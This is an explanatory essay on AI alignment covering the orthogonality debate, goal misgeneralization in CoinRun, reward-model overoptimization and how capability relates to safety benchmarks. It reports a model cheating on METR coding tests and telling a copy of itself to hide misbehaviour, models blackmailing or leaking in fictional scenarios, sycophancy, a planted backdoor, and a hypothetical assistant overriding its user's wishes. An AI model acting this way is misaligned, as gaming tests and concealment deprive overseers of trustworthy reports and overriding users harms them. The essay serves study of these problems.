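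Immanuel Kant held a view of this kind, according to *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021). He thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Armstrong cites a more recent argument, by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, that every agent is committed to respecting other agents' freedom and well-being. Roughly, an agent can't pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, so it must claim a right to them. It claims this right simply because it is an agent, so it can't consistently deny the same right to other agents.

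Gewirth's argument would apply to a paperclip maker as much as to a person. The doubtful step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maker could recognise that it needs freedom, and do everything it can to stay free, without thinking that anyone owes it freedom. Consistency would then not require it to grant others a right to freedom, because it would have claimed no such right for itself.

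In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström separates three claims that the realist needs: that there are objective moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them would compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who thought the first was 70% likely, and each of the others 70% likely given the ones before it, would give all three together a probability of 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34%.

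Häggström is sceptical of the package but doesn't claim to have refuted it. He admits that his own case for stable goals is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent system can keep a final goal such as making paperclips, which this kind of realist denies.

Bostrom has a different reply. Even if there are moral facts and every *fully rational* agent acts on them, he argues, a system could be superb at prediction and planning while lacking some faculty that full rationality requires. The realist might call that system irrational, but it would be no less effective.

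Armstrong asks what would happen if a system's designers, such as a dictator's engineers, didn't want it to be moral. They would try every method they could think of to stop its goals from drifting towards kindness. If intelligence always led to morality, every method would have to fail, even though the engineers knew what they were trying to prevent. Armstrong also quotes an online commentator who wondered how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

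Armstrong observes that eminent scientists have ranged from humanitarians such as Einstein to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. This counts against a tight link between intelligence and morality among people. But it is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because people may differ from one another in intelligence far less than they would differ from a superintelligence.

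### Does general intelligence include reflecting on goals?

Müller and Cannon argue, without trying to prove moral realism, that the usual case for existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction) uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise requires *general* intelligence, a wide range of abilities like a person's but greater, while the second is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal.

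They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, resembles an extreme version of the soldier. It plays better than any human, but it endangers nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board.

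To become dangerous, a Go program would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do this would stop there. It should also be able to consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go, or whether killing people is bad. People reconsider their goals like this all the time. An adult playing a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

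Häggström agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, but asks what standard it would use to judge them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers protecting ecosystems instead. It still has its original goal, so it compares the two options by how many paperclips each would produce, and it nearly always keeps that goal.

He does allow for unusual cases. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and promise a protected heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser complies. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal, because that leads to more paperclips.

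Häggström gives a similar answer about the Go program. It could evaluate the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the sentence may be false, and a more intelligent system would be less likely to accept it, just as it would be less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If the phrase means more suffering, the program could accept the sentence without changing its behavior, because none of its goals concern suffering.

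This reply is convincing for a system with one clear and fixed final goal, but less so for one whose goals are vague or conflicting, as people's are. Häggström suggests that people revise their goals partly because they don't know their final goals clearly. An AGI might be equally unclear about its goals, especially if it had learned from human writing, and reflection could then change them a good deal.

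Even so, Müller and Cannon haven't shown which goals the reflection would produce. Two people can think hard about their lives and make very different choices, one becoming a monk and the other an arms dealer. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that reflecting systems may settle on one of a limited number of goals, more than one but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. The goal a system settled on would then depend on its starting point, and developers would still have to choose a starting point that led to a good one.

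Müller and Cannon conclude only that the standard argument for existential risk is unsound, not that intelligence guarantees alignment. They accept that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say that they could be wrong and that the risk deserves investigation.

### If moral convergence were real

If the realist is right and every sufficiently intelligent system discovers the moral truth and acts on it, whether that would be good for people depends on what the truth is. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Häggström recounts, Bostrom considers the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. A system that acted on this would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best arrangement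 for producing pleasure, so it would replace us. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the system would leave the Milky Way to humans and animals and convert almost everything else.

More ordinary moral truths could also put a system at odds with the people it works for. If people in rich countries ought to give most of their money to the very poor, a perfectly moral assistant with access to its user's bank account might give away the user's savings. If eating meat is wrong, the assistant might refuse to order supplies for a steakhouse. It would be hard to call the assistant aligned with its users in these cases, even if it was doing the right thing.

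Moral truth also leaves many ordinary choices open. It doesn't determine whether a kitchen should be blue or green, so even a perfectly moral decorator has to find out which colour the owner wants.

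## If a system understands what people want, why might it not do it?

Knowing what someone wants doesn't make a person do it. A decorator who knows the owner wants a green kitchen can still paint it blue. A con artist may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do, and use that understanding to empty her bank account.

A superintelligent system could understand a wish perfectly and have no goal of granting it as the wisher meant it. Some people think this gap couldn't matter in such a system, and they argue with a puzzle about a genie that responds to a wish for a good life with a disaster. If the genie misunderstood the wish, it isn't superintelligent. If it can understand wishes, its makers only had to tell it to do what people mean. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, answered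 this in 2013 with the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care", which describes the case the puzzle leaves out.

Bensinger also pointed out that developers have to shape a system's goals before it is clever enough to advise them. By the time it can work out which goals they should have given it, it already has different ones and little reason to change them. Telling it to "do what we mean" helps only if it already has the goal of following instructions as they were intended.

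### What GPT-4 changed

Ten years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before.

Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. His claim is about something between understanding and caring, which he calls value identification: having a function that people can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is. A system might understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. According to Barnett, MIRI expected it to be hard both to build the function and to get an AI to pursue it. GPT-4 comes close to being the function, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and get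 roughly an ordinary person's judgement. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer.

His evidence includes MIRI's own stories. In one by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Both stories seem to be about following a badly specified goal literally.

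Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He says the stories were about how much has to get into an AI's *preferences*. Human wishes are complicated, so few goals match them, and a system can predict those wishes accurately without having such a goal. Another reply noted that a program that phones a random stranger to ask what is good would also be short, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment.

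Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early, before it could match people at science in general. But he denied that either of them had ever thought language was a major part of the alignment problem. He argued that anyone who treats progress in language as good news for alignment has to explain how it helps.

Both sides have a fair case about the history. The old stories read like warnings about badly written goals, and Barnett is right that language models mostly don't behave like Mickey's broom. But Soares had already written, in the abstract of a paper on value learning, that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. The commenter gallabytes suggested that early language ability helps in one way, because people can read a system's reasoning if it has to reason in text.

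Whether a system that behaves well now would keep doing so matters more than the history. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour carries over to new situations, as other learned abilities do. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thinks that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense. He sees the difficulty as making *powerful* systems keep caring in unfamiliar situations and when they pursue a goal much harder.

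### Why training corrects sight more reliably than goals

The main reason to doubt that good behaviour will carry over is how training works. Suppose developers train a household robot by trial and error, rewarding it whenever its owner presses a "satisfied" button.

1. Training changes the robot in whatever direction earns more reward.
2. If the robot misjudges where the cup is, it spills the tea. That loses reward whether its goal is to give the owner tea, to get the button pressed or to collect cups, so training pushes against the error in each case.
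3. Now take two robots that see equally well. One wants the owner to have tea, and the other wants the owner to press the button. In training, the owner presses the button exactly when the tea arrives, so the two robots act alike and earn the same reward.
4. The reward therefore gives training no reason to produce one robot instead of the other.
5. After training, the second robot may find a way to press the button itself. It will then use its good eyesight and steady hands to do that, and the owner will go without tea.

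Let *R* be the intended goal and *R*′ a different goal. If *R* = *R*′ in every training situation, any behaviour in training scores the same on both, so better computer vision raises both scores equally.

Bensinger argues that false beliefs give developers more evidence that something is wrong than bad values do. False beliefs about psychology, chemistry or economics usually come from poor reasoning, which also causes mistakes elsewhere, so there are many chances to correct it. A system that doesn't value human welfare can still get chemistry right. He imagines developers who want a system to fill the universe with diamonds. If the system really wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds for now will let it calculate more digits, it will make diamonds as diligently as a system that wants diamonds. Nothing in its training would favour a system that really wanted diamonds.

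The commenter 1a3orn objected that developers choose the reward. If half the training examples reward decent conduct, a system loses as much reward for indecent conduct as for a false belief. Later training can also make finer corrections. For example, a system that has learned never to lie can learn an exception by losing reward when it tells a Nazi where someone is hiding.

This objection is correct about differences between the goals that show up in training, but not about those that never do. A system that hides its real goal would make sure the difference never showed up. So a perfect training record can't rule out a wrong goal, though that doesn't mean training will produce one. Which goal a system learns depends on other things, such as which is simpler for the network to learn.

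### The coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall.

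They then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skill, but it had apparently learned to pursue something like "go right", which had earned exactly as many points in training as "get the coin".

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only 3.63 points above the baseline of 55.50%. The paper suggests that this difference could come simply from the agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

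Langosco and colleagues found that the cure was cheap in this case. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin. A rough calculation shows how little reward was at stake. If an agent that only runs right gets every coin at the end of a level and about 55% of the others, it averages

10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55) = 9.91 points,

against 10 for an agent that goes for the coin. A difference of less than 1% was enough for training to work on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports something similar. Agents that trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The 2023 paper also describes an agent that went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. It had kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward there.

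So a system won't inevitably learn the wrong goal, even when pursuing it earns the same reward as pursuing the right one. But Langosco and colleagues knew which levels to add because they knew which two goals had been confused. The developers of an AGI would have to anticipate such confusions, or notice them before the confusions caused any harm.

CoinRun is also a poor example of a system that *knows* what people want and doesn't do it, because the agent learned from pixels and points and presumably had no concept of its designers. It shows that an agent can skillfully pursue the wrong goal, but not that a model able to read the instruction "get the coin" would make the same mistake.

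### Vision models take shortcuts too

If training can't distinguish between two goals that earn the same reward, it also can't distinguish between two ways of classifying images that earn the same reward. Suppose all the images of cracked castings in the foundry's training set came from one old X-ray machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. A model can classify every training image correctly by looking for the mark. If it does, it will miss every crack once the foundry replaces the machine with one that doesn't print the mark.

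Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison, between misgeneralised goals and image models that rely on unreliable features. This is a serious objection to the claim that training corrects vision but not goals. Training corrects whatever lowers reward in the situations it covers, and a shortcut in vision can go uncorrected just as a wrong goal can.

The two cases differ more in how anyone can tell afterwards that something went wrong. The foundry can cut the castings open and find the cracks without asking anyone what a crack is. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to run to a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 runs that counted. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about the colour or the shape, and nobody could learn that by studying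 the maze.

As with the robot and the two crates, a capable system would have its own reason to remove a shortcut in its vision, whatever its goal, but no similar reason to replace a goal its developers hadn't intended.

Finally, failures of vision tend to be obvious, as when a robot drops a cup it can't recognise. A robot with the wrong goal still uses its abilities to pursue that goal, which is why Langosco and colleagues think misgeneralised goals might be more dangerous than lost skills.

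The contrast is therefore weaker for today's crack detectors than for an AGI. A small image classifier can't detect that it relies on a mark in the corner of its images, and it will keep relying on that mark until an engineer finds out.

### When the reward is only a proxy

In CoinRun the reward was right, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. But nobody can write down the right reward for most of what people want from a language model. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers is better, train a "reward model" to predict these choices, and train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

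Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimizes such a proxy too hard. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" scores. They then trained smaller proxy models on the large model's comparisons between pairs of answers.

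One way to push a proxy is "best-of-*n*" selection. The language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. As *n* grows, the chosen answers become less like the model's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which here equals

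KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

where log is the natural logarithm. Its square root, *d*, serves as the distance from the original model. The gold score then closely follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. At first the *a* term dominates and the answers really improve. The *b* term grows with the square of the distance, and eventually it wins.

Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that the proxy score rises in step with *d*:

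| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The true score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10, while the proxy score doubles between those points. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody will ever choose among 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on at most 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well up to 60,000. Many of their proxies were worse than the one in this table, so the true score began to decline within the range they tested.

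Part of the loss is simple bad luck. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus random noise. The answer with the highest proxy score will usually have had lucky noise, so its true score will be lower. If the true score and the noise both follow bell curves around zero, the expected true score is

proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 on the proxy has a true value of 2 on average. Noise of this kind would only slow the improvement, but Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, so something else must have gone wrong. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are usually better may give a high score to a very long answer that is mostly padding.

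Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, did better. This somewhat supports the view that capability helps with alignment, since a better measure of what people want is harder to exploit. A larger *language model* didn't help in the same way. When Gao and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model gained less from the training, and both did best at almost the same distance. The gap between the proxy and true scores was also nearly the same, so the larger model didn't exploit the proxy more.

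Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that their results also got worse after too much training, following a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding a correction for length didn't eliminate the decline.

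Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The model standing in for people had 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Gao and colleagues' gold model, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They derived a new law that accounts for how much comparison data the proxy learned from, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They describe performance as levelling off or getting worse beyond a certain point, so a decline isn't guaranteed.

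Developers can avoid much of the damage by stopping early, but to know when to stop, they need some way of measuring the true score. Gao and colleagues could measure it because they had built a model to stand in for people.

### A model that cheated on its test

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than any of these systems, and it can read instructions. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

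When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often didn't do the tasks as intended. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same software set-up.

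The result therefore depends on how METR scores the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

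This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way its designers didn't want. Passing the tests was a proxy for writing a working program. The model must have had the general knowledge that programmers don't want their tests bypassed, since even GPT-4 could have explained that. So the result is evidence against the idea that a system that understands what people want will automatically do it.

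It is weaker evidence about what the model was trying to do. METR thinks the wording of instructions and prompts also affects how often models cheat, so the model may sometimes have treated any way of passing as allowed. That explanation fits less well with some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment makes most sense if something in the model represented that people would object.

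METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It credited OpenAI with not training the model on its written reasoning, which would have pushed the model to hide its intentions there. But METR might become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less. A model that has learned not to get caught would earn the same reward as one that has learned not to cheat, whenever the monitors miss its cheating.

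### Whether skills travel further than goals

In 2022 Soares argued that this problem would get worse once a system's abilities start to work well far outside its training, because he expects its good behaviour not to generalise as far. He reasons that a system can learn from the results of its mistakes in any setting, and that the same few methods of thinking are useful in most of them. He sees no comparable process that would correct a system's goals towards what its developers wanted.

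His main example is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to leave descendants. Their skills carried over to things that no ancestor had done, such as flying to the Moon, but they didn't come to aim at leaving descendants. People who learn that sex evolved for reproduction don't give up contraception. Langosco and colleagues use the same comparison, noting that people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

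The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the example tells us very little about AI. Evolution shapes a person's brain only indirectly, by selecting genes that set up a learning process, and most of what someone knows and wants comes from learning during life. When a teenager starts to develop a taste for ice cream, evolution can't adjust her brain before it becomes a habit. Developers can come much closer to doing this with a model, because they adjust the model itself in response to what it does.

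Pope also explains the sudden growth of human abilities differently. For most of our ancestors' history, nearly everything an individual learned was lost at death. Once people could pass knowledge on through language and culture, it built up over generations, far faster than genes could change. AI training already keeps what a model learns from one step to the next, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump.

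This reply seems to be a strong objection to the analogy, because one shouldn't infer much about a directly trained system from a process that never directly adjusted anyone's brain. But Soares's conclusion doesn't depend on the analogy. The CoinRun agent was directly trained, and its skills still generalised further than its goal did. Pope's point does suggest that people could keep correcting the system as its circumstances change, which works as long as they can still recognise bad behaviour.

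### Alignment by default

There is also a case that understanding will lead to good goals with little extra effort, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls "alignment by default". A system that learns to predict huge amounts of data about people will probably form some internal representation of what they value, because that helps it predict what they do. Developers would then only have to make the system act on the representation it already has, and a modest number of examples might be enough to identify it.

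The CoinRun agent had no such advantage. It had to form its goal from pixels and points, while a language model is trained on countless accounts of what people want and why. Developers already use this head start by usually building a reward model from a language model that has finished its general training, so the reward model begins with what the language model has learned. Gao and colleagues' proxies started this way. They did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, then improved steadily with more. A few thousand comparisons is tiny next to the amount of text the language model had already been trained on.

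Some older fears have also faded, including the fear that training a model only to predict text might produce an agent with plans of its own. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* now puts this risk at 1% to 5%, down from 5% to 10%, because models trained that way have continued to act like predictors as they have grown. But the training text includes the words of liars and fanatics as well as helpful people, and a model that can predict all of them can also imitate any of them. The essay calls misaligned personas the main problem of this kind that developers have had to deal with so far.

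Knowing a lot about people also makes the wrong goals easier to learn. A model that represents what people want will also represent what they reward, and the two differ wherever people make mistakes. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 comparisons, and in 50 of them the raters preferred a confident wrong answer. The goal "do what raters approve of" agrees with all 1,000 comparisons, while "do what people want" agrees with only 950.

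After a little training, the model might adopt the first goal if it is simpler or more natural to learn. A lot of training would favour the second, because it earns more reward. Alignment by default may therefore depend on developers training lightly, but competition to build more capable models gives them reason to train hard.

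## Do more capable models turn out to be better aligned?

If understanding people leads to good goals by default, models should have become better behaved as they became more capable. But if skills carry over to new situations better than goals do, some of their behaviour may have become worse. Researchers can check by measuring capability and behaviour in many models and seeing whether the more capable ones behave better.

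The usual measure is a rank correlation. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety. Their ranks differ by 1, 1, 0 and 0. With *n* models and rank differences *d*, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*<sup>2</sup>) / (*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

If the two orders were the same it would be +1, and if one were the reverse of the other it would be −1.

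### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Safetywashing* to find out whether popular safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and rescaled each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most between models. If there were only two tests and their scores tended to rise together, each weight would be about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4.

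This one number accounted for 71% of the variation between the chat models, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Ren and colleagues used it as each model's capability score and compared it with safety tests, scored so that higher always means safer:

| Safety test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people think is right or wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
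| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes when the facts are missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
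| Sycophancy | Not repeating whatever answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

The general ability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA also count as tests of general ability. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

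The correlations also show that only some parts of alignment improved with capability. More capable models were better at knowing which claims are true, knowing what people consider wrong, and giving useful answers, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

BBQ shows the difference within a single test. Some questions include the facts needed to answer them, so a good reader can get them right. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Others leave out the facts, so the model has to avoid guessing from a stereotype, and more capable models tended to do slightly worse on these.

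Ren and colleagues suggest that the dividing line may be between moral knowledge and propensities, which is close to the distinction that Burnell and colleagues make in their AGI tests. They also warn against relying on that idea without measuring, because the result can depend on the formula. Calibration is an example. A model is well calibrated if it's right 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. One common measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 because it also rewards being right. Two models can both be perfectly calibrated on yes-or-no questions and still get different Brier scores. One that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time gets 0.09, while one that is always 50% sure and right half the time gets a worse score of 0.25.

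### When failing counts as being safe

A model can avoid doing harm because it doesn't try or because it isn't capable enough to succeed, so the absence of harm alone doesn't show that it is aligned.

AgentHarm, which tests how AI agents respond to harmful tasks with several steps, can make a weak agent look safer than a stronger one that refuses more often. Its main score is based on how much of each task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Suppose a weak agent tries every task but completes only 10% of the work. Its safety score is 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.90. A stronger agent that refuses 70% of the tasks and completes 80% of the work in the rest scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76.

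In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran AgentHarm on models released in 2024 and 2025. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models in their main comparison, scoring 0.89, although it had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't show how much of this result came from refusing. Mistral Nemo had the lowest GPQA score and got only 0.35 on AgentHarm, so a weak model doesn't always score well on safety.

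The problem matters most when people extrapolate. If a model becomes half as willing to do harm but three times as able, the harm it does rises by half. One developer could correctly report that the model's inclinations had improved, and another that it had become more dangerous.

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by leaving out dangerous science questions that none of three small models answered harmfully. Larger models and longer reasoning produced fewer harmful answers, even though larger models usually know more that could be dangerous. This is fairly good evidence that capability can help a model recognise a request it should refuse. But the gains levelled off, and some capable models still did badly. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 84.9% of the questions and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%.

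### Blackmail, leaks and small samples

Wang and colleagues also compared capability directly with conduct. They measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and success at ordinary work with 40 customer-service tasks. To measure misconduct, they used 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information.

Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at the tasks but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, so the models that knew more were generally better at the job and somewhat more likely to misbehave. But individual models varied widely. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini, which knew a lot more science, did so in 1%.

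The negative correlation became weaker when Wang and colleagues added more models. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 new models and −0.16 among all 40. The uncertainty is large enough that the true correlation may not have changed.

Another result in the same paper shows how misleading a small sample can be. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and a test of whether models recognise harmless behaviour as harmless in their first seven models, but +0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

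The company that made a model was a better predictor of its safety than its capability was. Among models of similar capability, the company accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaks, and more than half on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Among models from the same company, capability and safety were almost unrelated on average.

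Wang and colleagues call these results exploratory. They ran each model once on each test, the blackmail scenarios were fictional, and MMLU and GPQA don't measure how well a model plans or uses tools. The results still count against the idea that greater capability reliably leads to better behavior, because even on the larger set of models the estimate for blackmail and leaks is slightly below zero.

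Several later comparisons support the same conclusion. *aiXamine* (2026) concludes that a model's safety depends mostly on its post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also finds that a model may need to reach some minimum size before it can learn complicated safety behaviour. Capability would then be necessary for some kinds of good conduct, but not sufficient.

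*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests 15 models on scenarios about human rights in real life. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 but made the harm score 0.09 worse. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised capability by 0.61 and improved the harm score by only 0.11.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It compares how biased models are when a cue is plainly visible and when they have to solve a puzzle to find it. A model that behaves well only when the cue is obvious may have learned to react to certain words rather than to be fair. Across 14 models, those that were better at solving the puzzles tended to have a smaller gap in bias between the two conditions (correlation −0.46), although several capable models still had large gaps.

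Whether a larger model is better aligned also depends on whose wishes count. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that depart from a user's task without saying so, which it attributes to their alignment training. On safety topics, the paper's measure of this behavior was 12.7 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 44.3 for the 70-billion-parameter version. If the developer wanted the model to be careful with those topics, the larger model may be better aligned with the developer but worse aligned with the user.

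### How much correction a larger model needs

A developer doesn't have to release a model as it comes out of training. If a larger model starts out with more bad habits but is much easier to correct, then capability has still helped. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, therefore measures the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed standard. For each kind of problem *r*, he assumes that this effort is

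*B<sub>r</sub>*(*N*) = *a<sub>r</sub>N*<sup>*α<sub>r</sub>*</sup>,

where *N* is the size of the model or some other stand-in for its capability. If the exponent *α<sub>r</sub>* is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model does. If it's above 1, a developer has to spend a growing share of the budget on that problem.

Canale first reanalysed public data on Pythia, a family of small open models that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computation needed to reduce the attacks' success rate to below 10% grew as *N*<sup>0.60</sup>, where *N* is model size. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation (10<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 4).

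He then trained Qwen2.5 models of between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters to correct several problems, having written down his predictions and rules in advance. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so the exponents translate roughly as follows:

| Problem to correct | Exponent | Effort for the largest model, relative to the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
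| Saying that it would behave in risky ways | 0.48 | 11 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 83 times |

False answers became slightly easier to correct, which fits the high correlation that Ren and colleagues found for TruthfulQA. Sycophancy again had the worst result, and its exponent was too uncertain for Canale to say whether scaling helps.

He also planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. When he knew the trigger, he could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples. Safety training without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. As with the household robot, training can't correct a difference that never shows up during training.

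Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models, because the rate at which effort grows can change with model size. Suppose total effort for a model of size *N* is *N*<sup>0.5</sup> + 0.01*N*<sup>1.5</sup>. At *N* = 1 the first term dominates, and the total grows roughly as *N*<sup>0.51</sup>. At *N* = 100 the terms are equal, and the total grows in proportion to *N*. At *N* = 10,000 it grows almost as *N*<sup>1.5</sup>. Someone who had tested only small models would expect effort to grow more slowly than model size, and would badly underestimate the effort that large models need.

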